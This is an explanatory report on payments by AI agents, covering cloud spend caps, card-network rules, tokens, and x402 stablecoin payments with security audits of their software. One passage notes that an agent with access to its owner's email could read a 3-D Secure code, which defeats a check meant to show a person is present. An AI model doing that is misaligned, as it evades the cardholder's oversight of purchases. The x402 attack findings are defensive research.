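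Customers have to work out which action would stop the spending. One of AWS's examples blocks the account from starting new resources, which would leave the existing ones running. The action also depends on the same slow budget figures as the alerts. To allow for this delay, an AWS add-on sends an email at 80% of the budget and acts at 90%. On a $1,200 budget, that leaves $120, which the faulty agent would spend in 86 minutes.

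Google Cloud introduced a more direct cap in July 2026, as a public preview. It limits monthly spending on one service within one project, the unit into which customers divide their accounts (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). When spending reaches the limit, Google blocks further use of that service, within minutes for AI services, and leaves the customer's data and other services alone. Customers who have committed to buy a fixed amount of computing still pay for it.

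As of November 2026, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* still listed only the four services available when the preview began: the Gemini API, the business platform for AI agents formerly known as Vertex AI, Cloud Run, and Cloud Run functions, which run small pieces of code on request. Each cap still covered one service in one project, although Google said it would add more services.

Google enforces the cap quickly because it doesn't wait for the final bill. For services where it can, it estimates spending by multiplying usage by list prices, ignoring discounts and credits. A customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would therefore lose service after spending $800. Google also finishes requests already under way and charges for them, along with any other usage before the block takes effect. It warns in its Firebase guide that these are not "hard caps", and gives the example of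 a $10 cap that stops the service at $11.

For the research agent, the size of the cap would matter more than the delay. The owner can lose at most the unused part of the cap plus whatever the agent spends during the delay. With a monthly cap of $1,500 and a delay of ten minutes, a fault on the first morning of the month would run for 18 hours and cost about $1,514. On the morning of the 30th, after $1,160 of normal spending, the same fault would cost $354. Google lifts the block on the first of the next month, so if nobody has repaired the agent by then, it can spend the full $1,500 again. A customer who lifts the block by hand has no cap for the rest of the month unless they set a higher one.

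At the rate a thief spends, the delay becomes expensive. The table shows the loss after spending passes the limit, assuming the response works immediately after the delay.

| Response | Delay | Faulty agent, $2,000 a day | Thief, $7,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on the number of requests | 4 minutes | $6 | $467 |
| Google's cap on Gemini spending | About 10 minutes | $14 | $1,167 |
| AWS budget action | 8 to 12 hours | $667 to $1,000 | $56,000 to $84,000 |
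| Google's cost reports | 24 hours | $2,000 | $168,000 |

The ten-minute figure comes from Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, which introduced an earlier cap that applied only to Gemini projects. In *Feature Request*, a customer objected that ten minutes could still cost thousands of dollars. At the average rate of charges in Lúcio's case, ten minutes would have cost a little over $1,000. But his attacker made most of the requests in the first hour, when ten minutes would have cost more, so the objection holds for key theft.

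A cap on one service can also fail to prevent large charges from another. Google's list does not include the Firebase database that produced nearly all of Milkie Way's bill. A cap on Cloud Run would have stopped the program, but only after Cloud Run's own, much smaller charges reached the limit.

Other sellers added controls in the same months. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) separates limits on a billing period from limits on a single run of an agent. It lists Google in the first group with OpenAI, which put monthly limits back on its API in July, and Anthropic and AWS in the second. A limit on each run suits the research agent better. If the agent started one run a day, a well-enforced $60 limit would stop the fault at about $60 on any day of the month. But each of these controls covers only what its own seller bills, so an agent that uses three model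 providers needs three limits, and its owner could lose the sum of them.

### Why caps came so late

Providers had practical reasons to avoid caps. The measurements from 2014 had already shown that exact costs weren't available in time, so a cap based on them would have acted hours too late. A cap can also do more damage than the bill. A shop that goes offline on its busiest day may lose more in sales than it saves in hosting, and an attacker could use up a victim's cap to take the site down for the rest of the month. Storage is even harder to cap, because the provider can end the charge only by deleting the data or keeping it for free.

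A Netlify staff member told customers in *Limit bandwidth to avoid high billing caused by DDoS?* that "Our priority is to keep your site up", though the company might reconsider hard limits. *Netlify billing horror story* quotes its chief executive as later saying that Netlify preferred to leave free sites running during traffic spikes that didn't look like attacks, and to forgive bills from honest mistakes afterwards. Many customers wanted the opposite. *Simple question* came from someone who was willing to pay for a business account but would rather have the site go offline than receive a bill too large to pay.

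Google makes customers pay for what they use between reaching the cap and losing service. A seller could bear that cost itself, which would give it a reason to enforce caps faster. AWS now does this for refused requests to S3. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, promised years ago never to raise a customer's bill because of an attack, and called the usual practice "perverse".

Critics think sellers earn more without caps. Baker points out that OpenAI had hard caps on its API, removed them earlier in 2026 and then brought them back. He concludes that sellers adjust such controls to suit their own billing. His employer, Torii, sells tools for managing software spending, so it gains if customers distrust the sellers' controls. Davies found nine Google safety features that could have limited his loss, all off by default.

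The practical difficulties of exact caps don't fully explain why customers waited until 2026 for approximate ones. Google could already deduct Gemini use from prepaid balances within minutes, and it had known about the demand for years. eWeek's *Google Cloud Budget Notification Feature Helps Customers Limit Costs* describes an older feature that let customers write programs to shut services down when a budget message arrived, and mentions students and test projects as likely users. Milkie Way's founder knew of that method by 2020 but judged it useless against a fast loop because the message came a day late. The risk of an outage is a good reason to make caps optional, but it doesn't justify withholding them from customers running tests.

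Providers may not profit from the largest overruns. Milkie Way could not have paid its $72,000 bill, and a public dispute takes up a provider's time and damages its reputation. If uncapped use brings in extra money, most of it probably comes from overruns of a few hundred dollars that customers pay without complaint. Providers don't seem to publish the figures needed to check this.

Google has since moved towards limits by default. Replying to zanbezi, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said that Gemini customers in the lowest paid tier now lose service when they reach $250 in a month, unless they move to a higher tier. Such a limit is weak if the provider raises it automatically as spending grows, as Davies's experience shows.

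### Forgiven bills

Customers who can't stop the spending in time often ask the provider to cancel the charges. Before AWS changed its S3 rule, an answer to *Is there any charge for 403 requests over S3 bucket?* on its support site recommended asking for a credit or refund. Gao and Suarez also advise customers with a sudden spike to contact AWS.

Some providers forgive large bills often enough that it is close to a policy. Netlify's support team first told the customer with the $104,500 bill that it normally reduced such bills to 20%, which would have been $20,900, and then offered 5%, or $5,225. The customer posted the story online instead, and the chief executive cancelled the charge. He also said that Netlify had forgiven many bills over nine years without publicity, according to Cybernews. In *Clarification on DDoS Attack Fees and Protections 100k+ charge*, Netlify staff later told alex101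 that the company "absolutely" waives charges caused by attacks.

Google's decisions are harder to predict. It forgave Milkie Way's bill and waived Davies's, while Davies's bank credited back the payments that had already gone through. Other customers got only partial reductions. *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend* describes a student who trained a model for four hours, expecting to pay at most $200, and was billed £11,550. Google cut the bill by 75% to £2,887.72. A startup founder who replied to Lúcio also reported a 75% reduction, which still left about $20,000 to pay. *Google Cloud's predatory practices* and *Google AI Bill Shock* each report a 90% reduction, though in the second case the customer had asked for a full waiver.

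Some customers got nothing, at least at first. Google refused zanbezi. When Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reported the case of the business with the $82,314 bill, Google had offered it no adjustment. The customer in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* was still waiting after two months.

A delay can harm a customer even if the provider later forgives the bill. Milkie Way waited about ten days for a reply, with its projects suspended just before a launch. Lúcio described three support agents who each restarted his case while interest built up on the card. He also complained that Google gave some customers credits for future cloud use instead of cash. His shop would have needed about five years to use them up.

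These stories don't show how often providers forgive bills. People write about large bills and unresolved disputes, but a customer who gets a quick refund has little reason to post, and one who quietly pays $300 leaves no public record. The estimates of cloud waste don't help, because they measure unused resources rather than the outcomes of refund requests. Apart from anecdotes and the providers' own statements, there seem to be no public data on how many customers ask for refunds, how many get them or how much they recover.

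In the successful cases, a single seller could also see the whole loss and cancel it. If the research agent spread the $2,000 from its faulty day evenly over 200 sellers, each would sell it $10 of searches and documents instead of the usual 20 cents' worth. The owner would have to ask 200 sellers for refunds, though each had delivered what the agent ordered.

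## How can an agent pay by card?

An agent that buys from 200 sellers has to pay businesses its owner may never have dealt with. People can already pay an unfamiliar shop by card because both sides have a bank in the same card network, and the shop can ask the buyer's bank for approval on the spot. But the networks wrote their rules for a buyer who is present at the purchase, or who was present at an earlier one with the same seller. When an agent finds a new seller by itself, its owner has not been present at any purchase from that seller.

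### From approval to chargeback

Suppose the research firm opens an account with the data seller and saves its card there, and the seller charges it $1,200 at the end of the month. This is a card-on-file charge, meaning the seller charges a stored card with the cardholder's consent. It involves the firm, the bank that issued its card, a network such as Visa or Mastercard, the seller's bank, and the seller, which the networks call the merchant. A processor such as Stripe usually connects the seller to the other parties.

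The processor sends the amount and the card details to the seller's bank, which passes them through the network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank checks that the card is valid, that the firm has enough credit and that the charge doesn't look fraudulent. It sends its answer back by the same route within seconds. If the bank approves the charge, it reserves $1,200 of the firm's credit but doesn't pay anyone yet.

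The seller then submits the approved charge for payment. The issuing bank keeps a fee and sends the rest through the network to the seller's bank. The seller's bank and processor take their own fees, and the seller gets what is left. Settlement commonly takes one to three business days, according to Jin, Wu and colleagues in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026). Some approved charges never settle. In October, Mastercard began charging a fee in Europe when a seller goes 30 days without collecting or cancelling an amount approved in advance, according to PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*, a summary of rule changes for sellers.

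A chargeback remains possible for months after settlement. The time limit depends on the network and the reason for the dispute, but 120 days is common. With that limit, four monthly charges totaling $4,800 could be open to dispute at once, all for searches and documents the agent had already used.

### The fixed fee on every charge

Jin and colleagues give Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments, which the seller pays, as 2.9% of the amount plus $0.30. On a single monthly charge of $1,200, the fee is $35.10. If the seller charged for each $0.002 request separately, it would pay just over $0.30 per request, or about $6,000 a day in fees on $40 of sales.

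The percentage fee is $34.80 a month however the seller divides the $1,200. The rest of the cost is $0.30 per charge.

| When the card is charged | Charges a month | Size of each | Fees a month | Fees as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every request | 600,000 | $0.002 | $180,035 | About 15,000% |
| Every 250 requests | 2,400 | $0.50 | $754.80 | 62.9% |
| Every hour | 720 | $1.67 | $250.80 | 20.9% |
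| Monthly, by each of 200 sellers | 200 | $6 | $94.80 | 7.9% |
| Every day | 30 | $40 | $43.80 | 3.7% |
| At each $100 prepaid deposit | 12 | $100 | $38.40 | 3.2% |
| Once a month | 1 | $1,200 | $35.10 | 2.9% |

A charge has to reach about $14 before the fee falls below 5%, and the research agent takes more than eight hours to spend that much. Stripe would not process the charges in the first row, because *Machine payments*, its guide to selling to agents, sets a minimum of $0.50 for card payments, the price of 250 average requests. At the standard rate, a seller would pay about 31 cents in fees on that minimum and keep 19 cents.

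Card fees also rise when the agent buys from many sellers. If 200 sellers each charge $6 a month, the fees total $94.80, compared with $35.10 for a single charge of $1,200. An intermediary that charged the firm once could save the difference if it had a cheap way to pay the sellers.

Stripe could not make tiny card payments affordable by giving up its own margin, because the banks and networks also charge minimum fees. According to PayPal's summary, Visa now charges at least one cent for each approval of an online purchase in Canada, plus half a cent on purchases of $25 or less. Even that half-cent, a reduced rate for small purchases, is more than the price of an average request. In the United States, Jin and colleagues found that Visa's schedule of fees for issuing banks includes a flat $0.30 on certain supermarket debit purchases.

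Visa's accounts support the same conclusion. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had annual revenue of nearly $46 billion and processed 281 billion transactions. Its average revenue per transaction, excluding the banks' share of the fees, was therefore about 16 cents, or 80 times the price of the research agent's average purchase.

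### Network tokens

An agent that types its owner's card number into websites gives every seller a number that works anywhere. Card networks address this with network tokens, substitute numbers that each work only for a particular use. (These are unrelated to the tokens that AI models process.) *Card-First Agentic Payments*, by Zeta, a company that sells card software to banks, explains that the network can tie a token to one device, seller or sales channel, and could also tie it to one agent. If someone misuses the token, the network can cancel it without replacing the card.

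When the seller submits a token, the network looks up the real card number and passes it to the issuing bank, so neither the agent nor the seller needs to see the number. PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments* describes two more controls Visa applies to agents. A fingerprint or face scan links the token to a verified cardholder, and the issuing bank can limit what the agent spends.

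A token tied to one seller would have helped in some of the cloud cases because, unlike the tyre shop's key, it is useless to a thief anywhere else. The faulty agent sends its repeated requests to the right seller, so only a limit on the amount would stop them.

### Customer-initiated and merchant-initiated charges

Card networks sort online charges by who starts them. In a customer-initiated charge, the cardholder is present and approves that particular purchase. In a merchant-initiated charge, the seller collects money under consent the cardholder gave earlier, as with a subscription or a monthly cloud bill.

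Mastercard's *Credential on File Transactions* requires the first payment in a series to be customer-initiated, because that payment carries the cardholder's approval for the whole series. Later charges refer to that first payment. Visa uses an Original Transaction ID for this, and told sellers in December 2025 guidance that the ID helps issuing banks recognise individual subscriptions and confirm the customer's consent. Mastercard has used a Trace ID but is introducing a new identifier that will eventually replace it. According to PayPal, sellers and processors had until 1 December 2026 to comply, and Mastercard will begin penalties at the end of January.

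The data seller can bill the research agent's usage to a card without difficulty. A person at the firm entered the card and agreed to the terms, so the monthly $1,200 is an ordinary merchant-initiated charge. The card network doesn't need to be told that an agent made the requests.

Suppose that at three in the morning the agent wants to buy a $12 report from an archive the firm has never used. The archive can't submit a merchant-initiated charge, because there was no first purchase to refer to. A customer-initiated charge requires the cardholder to be present, and everyone at the firm is asleep. The law firm FBT Gibbons calls the required first transaction "structurally impossible" when the agent, not the customer, chooses the seller. The firm did consent, but it gave that consent to the agent. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* notes that the software may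 be acting on instructions given hours, days or weeks earlier.

An agent's card payment can fail when the issuing bank checks who is paying. Banks often check online purchases through a system called 3-D Secure, and European rules require a check of this kind for many payments. FBT Gibbons explains that the bank's software can examine up to 150 pieces of data, including the buyer's device, location and typing. An agent running in a data centre doesn't type and has no screen, so the bank is likely to ask for more proof, such as a code sent by text message. The agent can't supply the code, and the purchase times out.

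Some agents could get past this check. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) includes emailed codes among the options. An agent with access to its owner's email could read one, so the code would no longer show that a person was present.

FBT Gibbons describes two ways around the problem within the existing system. The first lets a seller or payment platform start the check without the cardholder, but only if it can point to an earlier approved payment or permission. The second is an exemption for corporate payments, which covers virtual cards and cards that a third party holds for a business. It suits a research firm better than a consumer, since it was meant for company purchasing. Even so, approval rates vary with how strictly each issuing bank applies its checks.

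### What Visa and Mastercard now require

Visa has since moved human approval from the seller to the agent platform. It released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). A platform that lets people buy through agents must register with Visa, confirm that each instruction came from the user, enforce limits that match what the user permitted, and keep records, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). FBT Gibbons adds that the platform has to use a token that Visa has issued for the purpose.

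For the $12 report, this means the archive would not need an earlier purchase by the firm, and the bank could rely on the firm's approved instruction to a registered platform. Visa has not added a third class of charge to the existing two, at least in the rules that FBT Gibbons examined. Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) describes the platforms as intermediaries and warns that most consumer law still assumes buyer and seller deal directly.

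Platforms let agents pay by card through Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's set of tools for agent purchases. The user registers a card, and Visa creates a token for it. The user also sets up a passkey, a login stored on a phone or computer and usually unlocked with a fingerprint or face scan. After the user approves a purchase instruction, the agent requests payment credentials from Visa, which checks the agent's digital signature before supplying them.

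According to its current documentation, Visa requires approval at each of three stages of joining, from a test system to live payments, and connecting to the test system alone takes about ten business days. A small firm is more likely to work through a company that has already registered and can act for many agents.

The process suits shopping better than metered use. In the 2025 developer guide, the agent shows the customer several options and buys the one the customer chooses. To get credentials backed by a passkey, the agent's platform has to name the seller and state the total price. That is easy for a flight, but on a metered service the total isn't known until the agent has finished. To pay for each request separately, the research agent would need to repeat the process 600,000 times a month.

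Mastercard has relied more on its products than on its rulebook. When FBT Gibbons compared the two networks in April 2026, Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents, so banks and sellers had to work out how the older rules applied. Through Agent Pay, its programme for these purchases, Mastercard registers each agent and gives it "agentic tokens", which let everyone involved see that an agent made the payment (Fourez, 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*).

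Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, stresses that sellers have to change little. The agent can enter a token in the card fields of an ordinary checkout form. Many shops block automated visitors, though, so Agent Pay uses Web Bot Auth, which has agents sign their web requests. A company that already carries the shop's web traffic, such as Cloudflare, can check the signature and let approved agents through. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same method and, as AAIF explains, also lets the shop see whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay.

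A token from one network doesn't work on another. AAIF notes that Stripe, Visa, American Express and Mastercard each designed their own limited credential for agents, and that nobody has published an open standard covering all of them. Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect partly addresses this with a single connection for several networks and protocols. It was in a pilot with selected partners in April (Visa, 2026).

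### Virtual cards and Shared Payment Tokens

The simplest way to give an agent a card today is to issue it a virtual one, a card number without a plastic card. A bank or card company can create it for a single purpose and with its own spending limit. It looks like any other card to the seller. The agent may still fail a 3-D Secure check, and the spending limit matters because the agent has to handle a working card number.

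A card limit also works faster than a cloud provider's spend cap, because the issuing bank checks the limit before approving each charge. Suppose the firm gave the agent a virtual card with a daily limit of $60, and sellers charged it in small batches as they delivered. Once the faulty agent reached the limit, the bank would refuse the next charge within seconds.

A card limit protects the firm only if sellers charge the card as usage occurs. Milkie Way's $100 card limit blocked Google's charge but did not reduce the debt.

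Stripe's Shared Payment Token does a similar job without giving the agent a card number. It is a permission to use a customer's stored payment method, with limits on use and an expiry date. An owner can issue one from Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The agent can then pay through the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), an open protocol by Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo that builds payment into a web request. Stripe's *MPP* sets out the steps:

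1. The agent asks the seller's server for a paid service.
2. The server replies with the price and the ways to pay.
3. The agent sends the request again, this time with the token.
4. The server has Stripe record the payment, then returns the service and a receipt.

The agent doesn't have to go through a checkout page or open an account, so it could buy the $12 report this way without involving a person. It could not buy a single $0.006 document, because the $0.50 minimum applies here too. MPP also accepts stablecoins, for which Stripe's minimum is one cent.

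Visa (2026) published a specification in March for using its card tokens in MPP, and promoted it for "micropayments for API calls", among other uses. The specification covers how to send and check the token. It removes the checkout page, but banks, networks and processors still charge their fees.

### OpenAI's retreat from checkout

OpenAI and Stripe also introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025 so that a person could complete a purchase without leaving ChatGPT. The shop remained the official seller, and Stripe supplied a Shared Payment Token for that shop and that order's total. FBT Gibbons notes that this keeps the card details away from the AI model.

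In March 2026 OpenAI narrowed the protocol to helping people find products and gave shops more freedom to run their own checkout. AAIF, whose working group on agent commerce has a co-chair from OpenAI, takes this as proof that new protocols must work with shops' existing systems. This is plausible because a shop's checkout also handles stock, delivery, tax and returns. But the change is little evidence of whether people want agents to pay, because a shop may object to losing its checkout even when its customers like the convenience.

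OpenAI is still working on payments. Visa announced a collaboration with OpenAI at Visa's 2026 Payments Forum to support secure payments by agents, according to Fintech News Singapore.

### Demonstrations, availability and volume

Agents have made real card purchases in many countries. In New Zealand, Mastercard's first Agent Pay transaction was for cinema tickets, bought with a Westpac debit card, and a second was for a hotel booking in Queenstown. In March 2026 Mastercard and Santander completed what they described as Europe's first live agent payment within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Mastercard has also completed live transactions across Latin America and the Caribbean.

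Visa (2026) announced in July that agents in Europe were buying from independent shops' own websites, after earlier tests on controlled storefronts. Visa's Agentic Ready programme also lets banks test agent payments with live cards and real sellers. These purchases show that banks can recognise and approve an agent's payment. However, the announcements describe individual transactions and trials, and give no figures for how often customers pay this way.

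The availability of agent card payments also does not show how many people use them. Mastercard planned to offer Agent Pay to all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, PaymentsJournal reported. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners with live services in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

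Few card payments seem to come from agents, though little data is public. Visa did not disclose how many of its 281 billion transactions came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that he expected its agent business to remain "very small" next to the rest of Visa through the next four quarters. Hobart-Williams also reports an estimate, cited by Mastercard in July, that purchases involving agents made up 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. If so, the average agent purchase was about half the size of the average online purchase. That is still far larger than $0.002, so the estimate mostly reflects shopping rather than small payments between programs.

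Agents are also still unreliable shoppers. In November, Visa (2026) published a test in which 22 AI models had to find out what a customer needed and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none fitted. The models failed in 42.8% of attempts, and even the best models failed in 17.8%. A cardholder who knows this has good reason to approve each purchase personally, which would make each one an ordinary customer-initiated charge.

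Visa expects payments between businesses, especially automatic payment of invoices, to be among the first to catch on. Invoices avoid both of the research agent's problems with cards, because an invoice is usually large enough to make the fixed $0.30 unimportant and normally comes from a supplier the business already knows.

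## How does a stablecoin payment inside a web request work?

Stripe's $0.50 minimum stops the research agent from buying a single $0.006 document by card, but a stablecoin transfer can be that small. With x402, the agent attaches the transfer to its web request, so it doesn't need an account with the seller or an earlier purchase. It could buy the $12 report at 3 a.m. from an archive its owner has never used. However, no bank guarantees the sale, and neither side can ask a card network to reverse it.

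Nearly all x402 payments use USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the American company Circle. A business customer sends Circle dollars, and Circle creates the same number of tokens. When the customer returns tokens, Circle destroys them and pays out dollars. Everyone else buys and sells USDC on exchanges. Circle backs the tokens mainly with cash and short-term US government debt, and earns the interest. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers share, records how many tokens each address holds. Whoever has the secret key to an address can spend its tokens.

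The US GENIUS Act of July 2025 takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It requires issuers to hold at least a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, to publish the reserve's contents each month, and to disclose how customers can redeem tokens. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has covered stablecoins since June 2024. Under it, only a bank or a licensed e-money institution may issue a stablecoin tied to a single official currency. Holders may redeem at face value at any time, and the issuer must put at least 30% of the money it receives into bank deposits and keep it there. Both laws forbid issuers from paying holders interest, so the research firm would earn none from Circle on its agent's balance.

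### One document, message by message

The name x402 comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web reserved long ago and hardly anyone used. Cloudflare's *x402* and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe the messages. For a $0.006 document, they run as follows:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the document.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the token, the blockchain, the seller's address and a time limit. It can offer several blockchains.
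3. The agent's software picks an offer it can pay, signs a transfer of $0.006 and repeats the request with the signed transfer attached.
4. The server sends the transfer and its own terms to a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain for sellers. The facilitator checks the signature, amount, recipient, expiry and balance. No money has moved yet.
5. The server prepares the document.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and reports the result.
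7. The server sends the document with a receipt for the payment.

A seller can do the facilitator's work itself, but x402's *Facilitator* recommends using a facilitator because the seller then doesn't need a connection to a blockchain. The check in step 4 is weaker than a card approval because it doesn't set money aside, so the agent can still spend the same balance elsewhere before step 6.

The sample reply in x402's *Payment Schemes* prices weather data at "1000", which means 1,000 millionths of a dollar, or $0.001, and gives the buyer 60 seconds to pay. x402 also has schemes for usage-based charges and for batches of small payments, but the fixed-price scheme dominates.

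### What the agent signs

A signed USDC transfer has six fields, according to Circle: the payer, the recipient, the amount, a start time, an expiry time and a one-time number. The signature covers all six, so a facilitator can't raise the price or send the money to itself. The signature also ties the transfer to one token on one blockchain. After the transfer goes through, the token's program on the blockchain records the one-time number and rejects any later transfer that reuses it, so nobody can charge the agent twice with one signature. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the signature is valid for 106 seconds.

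The six signed fields don't include the document's web address. The agent's software may send it alongside the signature, but anyone can alter it without invalidating the signature. The research firm could prove from the blockchain that it paid this seller $0.006 at a certain time, but not which document it paid for. The fields also don't identify who may submit the transfer.

On Solana, a blockchain with a different design, the agent signs a complete transaction in which the facilitator has agreed to pay the fee. If the recipient has never held the token, someone must also deposit about $0.25 to open a token account, which is more than 100 times the research agent's average purchase. Wang and colleagues counted 37,959 accounts that facilitators had paid to open, most of which closed after fewer than three transfers. They suspect that some people opened accounts in bulk to collect the deposits.

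### Fees

According to x402, the facilitator usually pays the blockchain's fee. Wang and colleagues examined 119 million x402 transactions from 2025 and put the total fees at about $202,000, or 0.17 cents per transaction. On average, then, facilitators paid nearly as much to move a payment as the research agent spends on a request.

Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that launched x402 in May 2025, runs the largest facilitator. It gives each seller 1,000 free transactions a month and charges $0.001 for each one after that, which is the whole price of a search. If the data seller had no other customers, it would pay $599 a month to collect the research agent's $1,200, compared with $35.10 for a single monthly card charge.

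The main Ethereum blockchain is far too expensive for this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, measured the computing a transfer needs there and put its cost at $0.94 at the prices they assumed. Here is each fee as a share of the price:

| Purchase | Coinbase's facilitator | Transfer on main Ethereum | Card, at Stripe's standard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, $0.001 | 100% | 94,000% | Below the minimum |
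| Document, $0.006 | 17% | About 15,700% | Below the minimum |
| Report, $12 | 0.008% | 7.8% | 5.4% |

x402 makes the single document possible and the $12 report very cheap, but 600,000 separate payments are still not a good way to spend $1,200.

### Inclusion in a block and finality

A payment first appears on a blockchain when the network includes it in a block, a batch of transactions. Most x402 payments run on Solana or on Base, a cheaper network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. Base adds a block about every two seconds. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a median settlement time of 1.1 seconds on Arbitrum, a network similar to Base, and 95% of payments settled within 2.3 seconds.

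A payment is not final as soon as a block includes it, because the network can still replace a recent block with another one. A payment in the discarded block disappears unless a later block includes it. Each new block added on top makes a replacement less likely. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) recommends that sellers on Base wait for at least three blocks when a purchase is worth less than $1 and at least twelve when it is worth more than $10. In simulations with two-second blocks, sellers waited a median of 6 seconds for the smaller purchases and 25 seconds for the larger ones. The recommendations depend on an assumed formula for how quickly the risk of replacement falls. The researchers saw no replaced blocks on Base's public test network during their measurements.

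Confirmation takes even longer under stricter standards. *A402* gives about 12.8 seconds for Solana and 13 minutes for Ethereum. Base posts its records to Ethereum, so a payment on Base takes at least 13 minutes to get Ethereum's full protection.

A seller of $0.006 documents has little reason to wait. The research agent makes about 180 purchases in 13 minutes, worth 36 cents in total, so the seller could lose at most that amount if Base discarded all of them. The archive selling the $12 report might well wait 25 seconds.

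### Deliver first or collect first

The seller decides whether to deliver the product before or after collecting payment. *x402 facilitator integration*, a guide from Fireblocks, which handles digital assets for businesses, suggests delivering first when the product is cheap or the seller can safely supply it again. It suggests collecting payment first for expensive, one-off deliveries that would be hard to refund.

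A seller that delivers before settlement may never get paid, because the agent's balance can run out or its signature can expire after the check. Wang and colleagues found that 1.99% of x402 settlement attempts on Base failed, compared with 0.018% on Solana. At Base's rate, about 12,000 of the research agent's monthly payments, worth $24 in total, would fail. The true loss would probably be smaller, because in 56% of the failures on Base somebody had already used or cancelled the signed transfer, and some of those attempts may have been harmless repeats of a payment that had gone through. Another 38.5% failed because the payer had too little money, and a seller that had already delivered would not be paid for those sales.

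A buyer that pays first may get nothing, because the seller's server may crash after settlement or a dishonest seller may keep the money. In the seven steps above, the seller does the work, collects the payment and then sends the result, so the seller risks working unpaid and the buyer still risks paying for a result that never arrives.

*A402* proposes a way to make payment and delivery happen together. The seller runs its service inside a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. The buyer's side supplies a signature that is incomplete without a secret number, and the seller sends the result encrypted with the same number. To collect the money, the seller has to complete the signature, which reveals the number and lets the buyer's side decrypt the result. Payments draw on a deposit, so most of them never reach the blockchain individually.

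The prototype answered requests in 0.34 to 0.37 seconds and handled up to 2,875 a second. The researchers compared it with an idealised x402 limited only by the speed and cost of the blockchain. They ran the whole prototype on one machine with a simulated service that always took 0.2 seconds, so the results show that the method adds little delay but don't show how it would perform with real sellers. Both sides also have to trust the maker of the processor. The proof shows which program ran, but not whether the document was any good.

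### What the security studies tested

Three studies from 2026 tested x402 software for failures like these. Wang and colleagues probed 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of x402 transactions. They wrote eight rules, such as "the payment must match the seller's terms", and found 49 violations, at least one at every facilitator. From these they derived 31 vulnerabilities. They used direct tests to confirm two cases of free service, three of wasted fees and one of theft. For the rest, they gathered strong evidence but did not run direct tests, to avoid harming real businesses.

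Ling and colleagues audited the four official software kits that sellers use to accept x402, written in TypeScript, Python, Java and Go, and also tested a live deployment by the company Thirdweb. *Five Attacks* covers three kits, one of them from Coinbase, and four live test services. Its audit of the kits gave these results:

| Does the seller's software... | Coinbase's TypeScript kit | Independent Python kit | Independent Rust kit |
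|---|---|---|---|
| Reject expired payments? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collect before delivering? | Yes | No | In one of two modes |
| Accept each payment only once? | No | No | In one of two modes |
| Tie the payment to the item? | No | No | No |
| Wait for several blocks? | No | No | No |
| Keep paid answers out of shared caches? | No | No | No |

**Delivery without payment.** Wang and colleagues judged that 12 of the 15 facilitators could let a buyer receive a service without paying, usually because a payment could pass the check and then fail to settle. Traffic limits can have the same effect. In one of Ling and colleagues' tests, the Thirdweb service answered 50 requests, but its default settings let only five of the payments settle. Sellers can prevent this by collecting payment before delivering, or by holding the finished answer until the payment settles. A busy seller should also turn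 away requests whose payments it can't process in time.

**A seller can deliver more than once for a single payment.** The blockchain accepts each one-time number only once, but the seller's server may not track which numbers it has seen. Ling and colleagues sent 50 groups of simultaneous requests through Coinbase's facilitator, and in 6% of the groups the seller delivered twice for one payment. In *Five Attacks*, a live test service gave 248 answers for one payment of $0.001. The seller or facilitator can prevent this by recording the number as "pending" before any work starts.

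An honest agent may repeat a request because the first answer never arrived, so the server shouldn't just reject the repeat. It can recognise the repeat by its one-time number and send the same answer again.

Neither audit found a kit that reliably tied a payment to a specific item. In all 100 of their trials, Ling and colleagues used a payment meant for one item to obtain another at the same price. Of the 868 hosts they found in Coinbase's public registry, 38% sold several items at one price. The data seller also charges one price, $0.006, for all its documents. If an agent swapped one document for another, the seller would still receive the right amount, so the harm is limited unless some documents are restricted or in short supply. The fix is to add a fingerprint of the whole request to what the agent signs, which requires changing the signed format.

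**Payment without delivery.** A signed transfer passes through the seller's server and sometimes through other companies' equipment. If someone on that path submits it before the facilitator does, the money still goes to the seller, but the facilitator reports a failure and the server refuses the request, so the buyer pays and gets no document. An outsider gains nothing from doing this. *Five Attacks* confirmed the problem on a live test service. The paper proposes that the signature name the facilitator that may submit it. A seller could also check its own address for the money before refusing the request.

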